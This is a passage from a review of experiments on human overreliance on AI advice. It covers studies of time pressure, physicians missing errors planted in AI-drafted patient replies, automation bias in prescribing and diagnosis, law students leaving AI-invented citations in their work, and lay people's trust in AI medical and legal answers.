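Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used a task that required no medical knowledge. Participants recruited online chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants followed.

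Swaroop and colleagues ran an experiment with 316 people. Some saw two timers, one for the 20-minute session and one that gave them 60 seconds for each puzzle, while others saw no timers. The puzzle timer turned red at zero, but participants could keep working. The table shows the averages for three of the arrangements the researchers compared. Accuracy was scored as 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for an acceptable one.

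| Arrangement | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timers | Accuracy, without → with timers | Overreliance, without → with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | Not applicable |
| AI answer first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then AI | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the AI's answer first, the timers made them much faster and significantly more overreliant. Their accuracy barely fell, partly because most of the recommendations they accepted were good. They scored about 0.6 points per minute without timers and 1.1 with them. Giving up a little accuracy for speed makes sense in a game that rewards the number of puzzles solved. A doctor answering messages could make the same trade-off, but a patient who receives a wrong answer doesn't benefit from the doctor answering other patients faster.

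An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, did not find a significant increase in overreliance. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and people who had been rushed kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so the researchers used separate groups in the larger experiment. The same problem may affect the pathology study, where everyone had already worked under the countdown before the AI round. If people were still hurrying to some extent, the study would understate the countdown's effect, although the two-week break may have reduced this carryover.

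### Why other experiments disagree

Researchers studied time pressure and automated aids long before chatbots. In *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure*, Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on an aid when they were rushed. This can improve results when the aid is better than its user, because someone with plenty of time may overrule correct advice that a hurried person would accept. Deferring to an unreliable aid, however, does harm.

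Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey (2020), *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, as evidence of the opposite effect, that time pressure reduces reliance. But Rieger and Manzey's main results concern performance. Their participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, either alone or with an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before the person inspected the image, the shorter limit reduced performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced performance only for people working alone. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The two studies therefore conflict over whether time pressure makes people use a good aid better, which is a narrower question than whether it makes them rely on the aid more or less.

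Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per image and an aid that was right 85% of the time. The novices did not rely on the aid more under the shorter limit. The researchers suggest that Rice's participants faced tighter limits and a harder task, and had a more reliable aid. Under the cost-benefit rule, all three differences would make checking less worthwhile, because each second is worth more and an error is harder to find and less likely. Both findings could therefore be right, but confirming this would take an experiment that varied all three.

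The effect of time pressure may also depend on whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own. Swaroop and colleagues discuss an experiment in which participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. Cutting the time for the second step usually reduced reliance on the AI. With little time to reconsider, people tended to keep their first answer.

People under time pressure can rely more on an AI without checking it less carefully. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants had unlimited time to answer. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer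 in 17.7% of the 2-second trials and 14.8% of the 10-second trials. Their first answers were less accurate after a brief look, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more reason to defer to it.

Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of system errors that people accepted. When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced accuracy by 44% in the 2-second trials and 31% in the 10-second trials. But each participant saw only two such errors per time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In the pathology study, reliance rose measurably, but there were also too few harmful cases to show whether they had become more common.

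### Doctors with a shorter visit

Doctors with short appointments can skip topics as well as hurry. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI models with 137 primary-care physicians who had answered a survey in 2017. The survey described two patients and asked how likely the physician was to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive services, such as cancer screening or giving up smoking. The visit lasted 40 minutes in one version and 20 in the other, with only five of the 20 available for prevention.

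With the shorter visit, the median number of services that respondents were likely to discuss fell from 11.5 to 4 for one patient and from 9 to 4 for the other, although these figures appear to combine the physicians with the models. The services that remained tended to be those that add more years of life.

The physicians also disagreed more with one another. The standard deviation of their ratings on a five-point scale rose from 0.77 to 1.39 for the first patient and from 0.86 to 1.33 for the second. The survey did not show that individual physicians contradicted themselves. It is only indirect evidence about checking, because it involved neither a running clock nor AI advice. If doctors' choices of which checks to skip vary in the same way, two doctors with the same inbox might skip different ones, and neither could assume that the other had made any particular check.

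### Lawyers and AI-written text

A limited search found no experiments that varied how long lawyers had to check AI advice or how long clinicians had to read AI-written text. Such experiments may still exist.

In the closest legal study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), law students reviewed debt-collection cases with or without AI. They had ten minutes per case, compared with an average of about four in real work. The researchers note that a tighter limit might make unaided reviewers miss more defects, which would increase the AI's advantage. It might also reduce the time saved, since AI would save no time if both groups used every available minute.

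Some evidence about generative AI comes from outside medicine and law. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure led people to follow more of the AI's bad advice and make less use of its good advice. Greater trust in the AI would not explain both changes, because it should have increased the use of good advice too. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

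*Offloading Score* (2026) describes an experiment with a deadline closer to a real one. Participants have either one hour or four to build web applications with any AI tools they like. The researchers want to validate a new measure of reliance. They expect it to be higher in the one-hour group because they consider the evidence that time pressure increases reliance to be robust. The luggage-screening experiments cast doubt on that assumption. If the two groups scored the same, the measure might be faulty, or the shorter deadline might not have changed how much people relied on AI.

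### Stopping sooner and trusting more

The best support for satisficing comes from the puzzle timers. Participants who saw the AI's answer first took an average of 41 seconds per puzzle, well below the 60 seconds allowed, so most of them were not running out of time. The groups with and without a visible timer had the same 20 minutes and the same bonus for the best performer, so someone who calculated the value of each minute should have worked at much the same pace in either group. The timers seem instead to have led people to settle for a lower standard, though some may have read the 60 seconds as a hint about how much care the researchers wanted.

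The participants kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, which is also consistent with a lowered aspiration level, since it may not recover as soon as the pressure ends. But they may also have learned a faster way to solve the puzzles, in which case they had no reason to slow down.

The theory needs a small change to fit the pathology results. It describes a satisficer who either accepts or rejects the AI's estimate, but a pathologist can also choose a number in between. Psychologists have long described people as starting from a number they have seen and adjusting it until it seems plausible. If a countdown makes pathologists stop adjusting sooner, they will end up closer to the AI's estimate. That would explain why errors were larger but not more frequent, if the difference in size is real.

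Satisficing predicts that hurried people will stop sooner, but not by itself that they will trust AI more. What they accept depends on which answer they already have and how good it looks. A doctor with an AI-drafted reply on her screen sees the AI's answer first, and Swaroop and colleagues found the most overreliance under time pressure in this arrangement. A lawyer's draft is more complicated because she can accept some parts and check others. None of these experiments offered that choice, so their results can't be used to predict which citations she would leave unchecked when short of time.

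## Experiments on whether doctors and law students catch errors

Most of the countdown experiments used numbers, photographs or puzzles. To test whether professionals notice mistakes in medical advice, researchers plant errors in it, called seeded errors. They then calculate the miss rate, which is the share of seeded errors that the person checking fails to correct.

### Faulty replies to patients

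Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors with an inbox much like the one described at the start. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of them, and only one physician corrected all four.

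Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in the four drafts. One misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, but only seven to nine sent each draft unedited, so at least four per draft must have made edits without correcting the error. A hospital that assumed every edited draft had been checked would have counted those replies as safe.

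The child had diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal without prompt treatment. When the body has too little insulin, it burns fat instead of sugar, and the resulting acids build up in the blood. The condition often causes vomiting and stomach pain, as a stomach virus does, but great thirst, frequent urination and deep, rapid breathing point to ketoacidosis. The message described textbook signs, according to Medical Economics, but the draft gave generic information about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

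Looking up the facts in such a draft would not expose the error, because advice like resting and taking small sips of fluid is sound for a stomach virus. A physician has to reread the original message and ask what else could cause these symptoms. That might take only a minute, but a fluent reply about a common illness gives her little reason to do it.

At least 13 physicians also missed the misspelt drug name, even though it was visible on the page. One example of each kind of error is too few to show which kinds are hardest to find, but the result is consistent with Fox and colleagues' suspicion that people miss omissions about as often as other errors.

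Afterwards, 90% of the physicians described the drafts as trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. That is plausible, but no group answered the messages without AI. Some physicians might have suspected a stomach virus even without the draft, so the experiment can't show how many misses the drafts caused.

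### Wrong advice for physicians trained in AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

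Half of the physicians received all six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle, clinically significant errors that a trained doctor could identify. Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the possible diagnoses she listed, her evidence for and against them, and the next steps she proposed.

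Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Scores for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Both differences were statistically significant. The first-choice score allowed partial credit, with 18 points for the best diagnosis, nine for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath.

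These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with wrong advice averaged only about 62% on the three cases with errors, roughly 23 points below the comparison group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect physicians who never consulted it, they lowered the scores of those who did by about 33 points on those three cases.

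The trial cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice, because every physician had access to AI. If physicians working alone would have scored 85%, the wrong advice accounts for the whole difference between the groups. If they would have scored 73%, the group given wrong advice did no worse than it would have without AI, and the difference is what the other group gained from good advice. The true figure could be between these two or outside them. The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group.

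The advice in the trial was also wrong in half of the cases, far more often than a doctor would ordinarily encounter. If it were wrong in 5% of cases and each error lowered scores as much as in the trial, the average score would fall by about 1.4 points instead of 14. But each error might do more damage in practice, because people become worse at noticing errors when they are rare. Both groups had the same 75 minutes, so the trial did not measure the effect of time pressure. A follow-up trial has since tested whether warning cues make physicians more careful.

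### Wrong alerts compared with no alerts

An older experiment includes the comparison that Qazi's trial lacks, though it used conventional prescribing software, not a language model. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to enter prescriptions for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list of drugs to prescribe included one that would be dangerous for that patient, which the students were supposed to leave out.

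For three of the patients, the software correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For another three, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one. For the remaining three, the alerts were switched off, and the students knew this. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers told them to always use it to double-check the alerts.

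| Alerts | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students missed 49.1% of the dangerous drugs with no alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with wrong ones, so an imperfect system could still reduce the total number missed. If the software is right for a share r of patients, the students miss 8.3r + 77.8(1 − r) per cent of the dangerous drugs, which is lower than 49.1% whenever r is above about 41%. If leaving out a safe drug counts as an equally serious mistake, this threshold rises to about 67%. The calculation assumes that people would respond to alerts in the same way however often they were wrong, which is unlikely, since they would probably learn to ignore a very poor system.

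Qualified clinicians can also do worse with wrong advice than without it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy from their baseline to 61.7%. An accompanying editorial predicted that the usual time pressures of clinical work would make such errors worse, but the trial did not test that.

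### How much the prescribers looked up

Lyell's prescribing software also logged each time a student opened the drug reference and how long it stayed open, which is a rare direct measurement of verification. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, found that students who used the reference spent 34% of their time on it when there were no alerts, 18.2% when the alerts were correct and 26.6% when they were wrong. The alerts led students to check less even though there was no time limit.

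The wrong alerts also made students less likely to open the page about the dangerous drug, which is one way that omission errors arise.

In the scenarios without alerts, 35% of participants missed the dangerous drug despite having opened the page that explained the danger, as did 46% in those with wrong alerts. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". So although a record of the sources a person opened is better evidence of verification than an approval click, it doesn't prove that the person compared those sources with the advice.

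Students who made errors spent a smaller share of their time on the reference. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think reduced checking very likely caused the errors. Reduced checking probably contributed, but the researchers controlled only the alerts, not how much each student checked. More conscientious students may have checked more and also thought harder about each patient.

In the logs, the typical time per scenario rose from 2 minutes 45 seconds with three drugs to 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight, but the share spent on the reference fell from 33.6% to 19.5%. Together, these figures imply roughly 55 seconds of reading for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight, or about 18 seconds per drug and 8 seconds per drug.

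Surprisingly, the students did not miss significantly more of the dangerous drugs on the longer lists. They opened the page about the dangerous drug about as often as they did with the short lists, so they may have saved time by skipping drugs they already knew to be safe. That would be the right choice under the cost-benefit rule. The researchers suggest another explanation, that even the short lists were demanding enough to produce the full automation bias.

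Their second explanation draws on *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies, six of them in health care. The review found that automation bias also occurs in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where it is demanding to confirm that the automated advice is correct. Lyell and Coiera call this demand verification complexity. The prevailing view had been that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. The pattern is tentative because few of the studies reported a statistical comparison with people working without automation. It agrees with the maze experiments, though, in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking it became easier.

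Verification complexity depends on what each check involves as well as the number of items. Looking up eight drugs takes longer than looking up three but is no harder. Checking the single judgement in the draft about the child is harder because it means repeating most of the diagnosis.

### What experience protects against

Medical students might check poorly because they still know little medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez reviews, therefore compared 27 radiologists with different levels of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a rating beside each image that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

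| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would conclude that beginners could read mammograms about as well as experts. The difference appeared only when the AI was wrong, and even the most experienced group then rated fewer than half of the images correctly.

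Sánchez notes that the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. As in Qazi's trial, the drop is measured against performance with correct advice. If that advice helped, the drop overstates how much worse participants did with wrong advice than they would have done alone.

Less experienced doctors may also have the most to gain from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of rare blood disorders, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model made less experienced physicians more accurate but did not help specialists. Biased answers from the model removed much of the gain, and the physicians who benefit most have difficulty telling whether an answer is biased. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a similar difficulty among second-year medical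 students, who did not reliably tell when AI influence helped them and when it harmed them.

These failures may have little to do with AI itself. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy about as much in both cases. A junior doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis might also have accepted it from a senior colleague. If so, telling her that AI is unreliable would solve only part of the problem, because she would still have no judgement of her own to compare the advice with.

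### Doctors who reject correct advice

People who check AI advice can also do harm by rejecting correct advice. Suppose a model diagnoses 90 of 100 cases correctly. A doctor who accepted every diagnosis would make ten mistakes. If she instead corrected half of the wrong diagnoses but replaced one in ten of the right ones with a wrong one, she would remove five mistakes and add nine, for a total of 14.

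In general, checking reduces the number of mistakes only when

p × c > (1 − p) × o

where p is the share of advice that is wrong, c the share of wrong advice that the checker corrects and o the share of right advice that she replaces with something wrong. As models improve, p falls and the condition becomes harder to meet. If the model errs in 2% of cases and the doctor corrects half of those errors, she must wrongly overturn no more than about 1% of the correct answers. An institution that measured only the miss rate would not notice if she overturned more. Mistakes can also differ in seriousness, so it may still be worth overturning several harmless answers to prevent one fatal error.

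*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that doctors fail to benefit from good advice. The study gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases, either with ordinary reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians averaged 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, which was not a significant difference either.

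The 74% is not a reliable substitute for the missing comparison in Qazi's trial, because the cases and the doctors were different. It is close to the 73.3% that his physicians scored when some of the advice was wrong, but that may be a coincidence.

Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression. They also suggest that physicians wrote poor prompts, in which case GPT-4 may never have shown them the answer it gave when tested alone. Only the first explanation is underreliance. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare each physician's answer with the advice she received.

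A second trial, on treatment decisions, was more favourable to pairing physicians with GPT-4. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, report that GPT-4 significantly improved physicians' performance, though physicians using it still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues then tested whether doctors would change their minds. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort and answered four questions about the patient's care. After each answer, they received help from GPT-4 and could revise their response. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Many of the gains came from the first question, which only 12% had initially answered correctly. The correct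 answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but 62% had chosen a stress test within two or three days.

These doctors were willing to change their first answers. But the study has no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, and it covers only one patient. The written summary given to GPT-4 also described a subtle abnormality that the doctors had to find themselves on a heart tracing, although the researchers doubt that this explains the result.

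The results depended heavily on ChatGPT's advice being right. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the mistake most of the doctors had already made. People who check advice against their own first judgement get no warning when both contain the same error.

The order of events may explain some of the differences between these experiments. Biro's physicians had a finished draft in front of them and often accepted it, while the physicians in the first Goh trial had to question GPT-4 themselves and gained little from it. Both groups may have settled for the answer that took the least effort. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that primary care doctors judging skin lesions also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. But the chest-pain experiment shows that people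 who answer first can still be persuaded, at least when a clear recommendation follows immediately.

Newer research uses live conversations instead of written cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an AI system listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while physicians questioned the patient. The researchers found a sign of overreliance. They also cite recent work in which AI appeared to help more when doctors were trained to use it or followed a procedure designed for working with it. Together with Qazi's results, this suggests that training may help doctors benefit more from correct advice but not protect them from wrong advice.

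### Law students and invented sources

In the main legal trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) asked law students to complete six tasks. Instead of planting errors, they counted the hallucinations, such as invented cases, in the finished work. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), describes the tasks as similar to a junior lawyer's. They included writing to a client, analysing the complaint that opens a lawsuit, and drafting a persuasive letter and a non-disclosure agreement.

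For each task, the students worked without AI, with o1-preview or with Vincent AI. OpenAI's o1-preview is a 2024 "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. Vincent AI searches a collection of legal sources and bases its answer on what it finds, so users can compare the answer with the sources.

LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the results of the preprint, which covered 127 students. In five of the six tasks, Vincent AI reduced the time taken by 14% to 37% and o1-preview by 12% to 28%. Both tools also improved the quality of the work in four tasks. The finished assignments contained 11 hallucinations when students used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent AI. According to *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the preprint's summary on the Centre for the Governance of AI website, students with Vincent AI produced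 roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI.

If every student completed all six tasks and each tool was used for a third of them, there were about 254 assignments per tool. At most, about one in 23 assignments done with o1-preview and one in 85 done with Vincent AI contained a hallucination. These numbers are too small to compare the tools precisely.

The hallucination counts also do not show what share of the AI's hallucinations the students missed. Students might have removed a hundred and left 11, or started with 11 and caught none. Vincent AI's lower number could mean it invented less or its links to sources made checking easier. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the AI's original answers with the work students handed in.

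The students with AI generally finished sooner. If o1-preview saved a student 28% of the time on a two-hour task, she had about 33 minutes left. At a minute per case, that was enough time to confirm that more than 30 cited cases existed. Students therefore probably left in at least some of the invented sources for reasons other than lack of time.

Quality improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence that the tools improved accuracy was mixed, except in one task where students used o1-preview to analyse a single document they had been given. If AI makes weak work more polished without making it equally more accurate, good writing becomes a less reliable sign that the law is right, which is a problem for a supervising lawyer who stops checking once a memo looks competent.

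In the published version of the trial, Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks, compared with 34% to 140% in the preprint. They still conclude that Vincent AI did not introduce additional hallucinations. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives the number of students as 137. Clio sells Vincent AI, but the two AI companies gave the researchers only free access to the tools, and the funding came from law firms and the universities.

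*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where GPT-4 helped, the least skilled students gained the most, much like the less experienced physicians in the study of blood disorders.

More recently, according to Midwest Frontier AI, Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota ran a trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. The students used AI to combine legal materials, apply the resulting rules and revise their analysis. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used AI early in the process did better later, even after they lost access to it. If they learned the relevant law along the way, they would also be better prepared to check a later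 AI draft. The risks the researchers discuss arise during revision, when AI alters an analysis the student has already written.

All of these legal trials used students, who had neither court sanctions to fear nor a practising lawyer's caseload.

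## Experiments with patients and other lay users

Experiments with lay people mostly test whether they can recognise bad advice just by reading it, because they may have little else to check it against. Someone who asks an AI system whether a mole is cancerous, for example, may have no source to consult, whereas a law student who doubts a citation knows where to look it up. The main experiments did not vary how much time people had.

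### Following a wrong diagnosis

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public studied a short guide to the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each participant then classified 12 photographs as melanoma or an ordinary mole. Afterward, an AI system diagnosed the same photographs, getting ten right and two wrong for every participant.

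Some people saw only the system's diagnosis and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
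|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Xu describes the effects of written explanations as "about 13%" and "about 21%" in Columbia DBMI's article about the study, but these are percentage points too. With ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones, the average change is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or 7.65 points, which matches the overall gain in the table.

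A company that measured only average accuracy would choose the written explanations, even though they did the most damage when the AI was wrong. On these figures, they produce higher average accuracy than the bare diagnosis if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming people respond the same way however often it errs.

The ranking in the table is uncertain because each person saw only two wrong diagnoses. Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, adding a written explanation did not significantly change people's accuracy when the AI was right or when it was wrong. But explanations did significantly widen the gap in accuracy between those two cases.

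The averages also give equal weight to missed cancers and false alarms. With the AI's help, people became about 11 points more accurate on ordinary moles but hardly any better at recognising melanomas, so the benefit was mostly fewer false alarms.

### Why a plausible explanation is not a check

In one case the AI diagnosed melanoma in a mole that was irregular but not cancerous. GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. A participant could confirm this from the photograph, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too, and she would need to have seen many moles to judge how much the asymmetry mattered. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented features, but a diagnosis could still be wrong when the features described were real.

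The explanation also depended on the diagnosis, because the researchers gave GPT-4V the AI system's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list the reasons for it. They asked it to follow the ABCDE rule, a checklist that starts with asymmetry, border and colour. Participants had just learned the same checklist from the guide, so they had little else to check the explanation against. A chatbot that makes its own diagnosis and can express doubt might mislead people less.

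An explanation helps a reader judge a diagnosis only if it is usually less convincing when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the AI is right five times out of six, and a trained reader is convinced by 90% of the explanations for right diagnoses but only 40% of those for wrong ones. When an explanation convinces her, the chance that the diagnosis is right rises from 83% to 92%. If an untrained reader is convinced by 90% of both kinds, the chance stays at 83% even when an explanation convinces her, though she may feel more certain.

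Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had a written explanation. Xu explains in the same article that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's reasoning with what she knows, while a non-expert may use that reasoning to form her opinion.

The highlighted route in the maze experiments could help because anyone could see where it crossed a wall. An untrained person cannot spot a wrong diagnosis that easily from a photograph of a mole.

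### What medical training adds

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The photographs covered a much wider range of skin conditions, and the physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy was 21.5 percentage points higher with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed.

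The researchers conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. They may have, but their accuracy was already low, so it could not fall much. A physician who followed the AI without question and replaced her own wrong diagnosis with its wrong one would score the same as before. Lay people started at about 70%, so their scores could fall much further.

A better comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. More of the students were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as giving correct answers only when the AI was right. But people can also fit this definition because they lack knowledge. Each physician saw two or three wrong diagnoses from the AI on average. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of getting all of those cases wrong and being counted as deferential.

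Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, and the diagnosis alone raised it by 25.8, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. However, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the explanations. The form of the explanation may also matter, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) have studied this question in radiology.

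Some participants in both groups saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. Xu and colleagues report in their summary that this led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong, but their detailed results are less clear. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first increased the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points, but the increase was not significant after adjusting for their backgrounds. Among physicians with written explanations, the share rose by 19 points.

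Final accuracy over all the photographs was about the same in either order, but few of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, so some harm might not show up in that average. Besides the order, the groups differed in whether they could see the AI's diagnosis when they made their final decision. People who answered first could see it, but the researchers hid it from those who had seen it first.

### Recognising bad advice by reading it

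Chatbots often give short answers with no separate explanation. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, each with about 100 lay people, on whether they notice when such answers are poor. Before the experiments, GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online health service, and four physicians graded its answers for accuracy.

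In one of these experiments, people imagined being the patient and rated answers without knowing who had written them. The ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 5, except in the first column.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Would follow it | Would look for more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 3.88 |
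| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.94 |

The last column is the most relevant to verification. People were slightly more inclined to look further after a low-accuracy answer from GPT-3 than after a high-accuracy one, but this inclination did not differ significantly among the three kinds of answer. The faults in the low-accuracy answers apparently did little to prompt readers to check them.

The title's claim that people "over trust" AI is stronger than this evidence supports. GPT-3's answer counted as low in accuracy even if three physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it accurate, so the category could include answers that no physician had called wrong. The graders also appear to have known that an AI had written the answers. Other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Some of the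 "low accuracy" answers that people trusted may therefore have been accurate.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 lay people in the United Kingdom. GPT-4o and three specialist lawyers had each answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, on a scale from 1 to 9.

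When participants did not know the source, they rated GPT-4o's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a second experiment, the ratings were closer, at 7.08 for GPT-4o and 6.82 for the lawyers. When labels showed who had written each answer, the ratings were 7.42 and 7.30, and the difference was not significant.

In the third experiment, people tried to tell lawyers' answers from AI-written ones. Given one of each, they would rank the correct answer as more likely to be the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Shekar and colleagues' participants did no better than chance with medical answers. Someone who recognises AI-written advice still has to find out whether it is right.

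Schneiders and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of the advice, so the preference for GPT-4o was not necessarily a mistake. One question concerned a council that had refused permission for a metal fence and told the owner to put up a plain timber one. GPT-4o advised the owner to comply and consult a professional, and cited two planning statutes. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless special restrictions apply, as in a conservation area. GPT-4o's answer did not mention this rule, and a lay reader could miss the omission.

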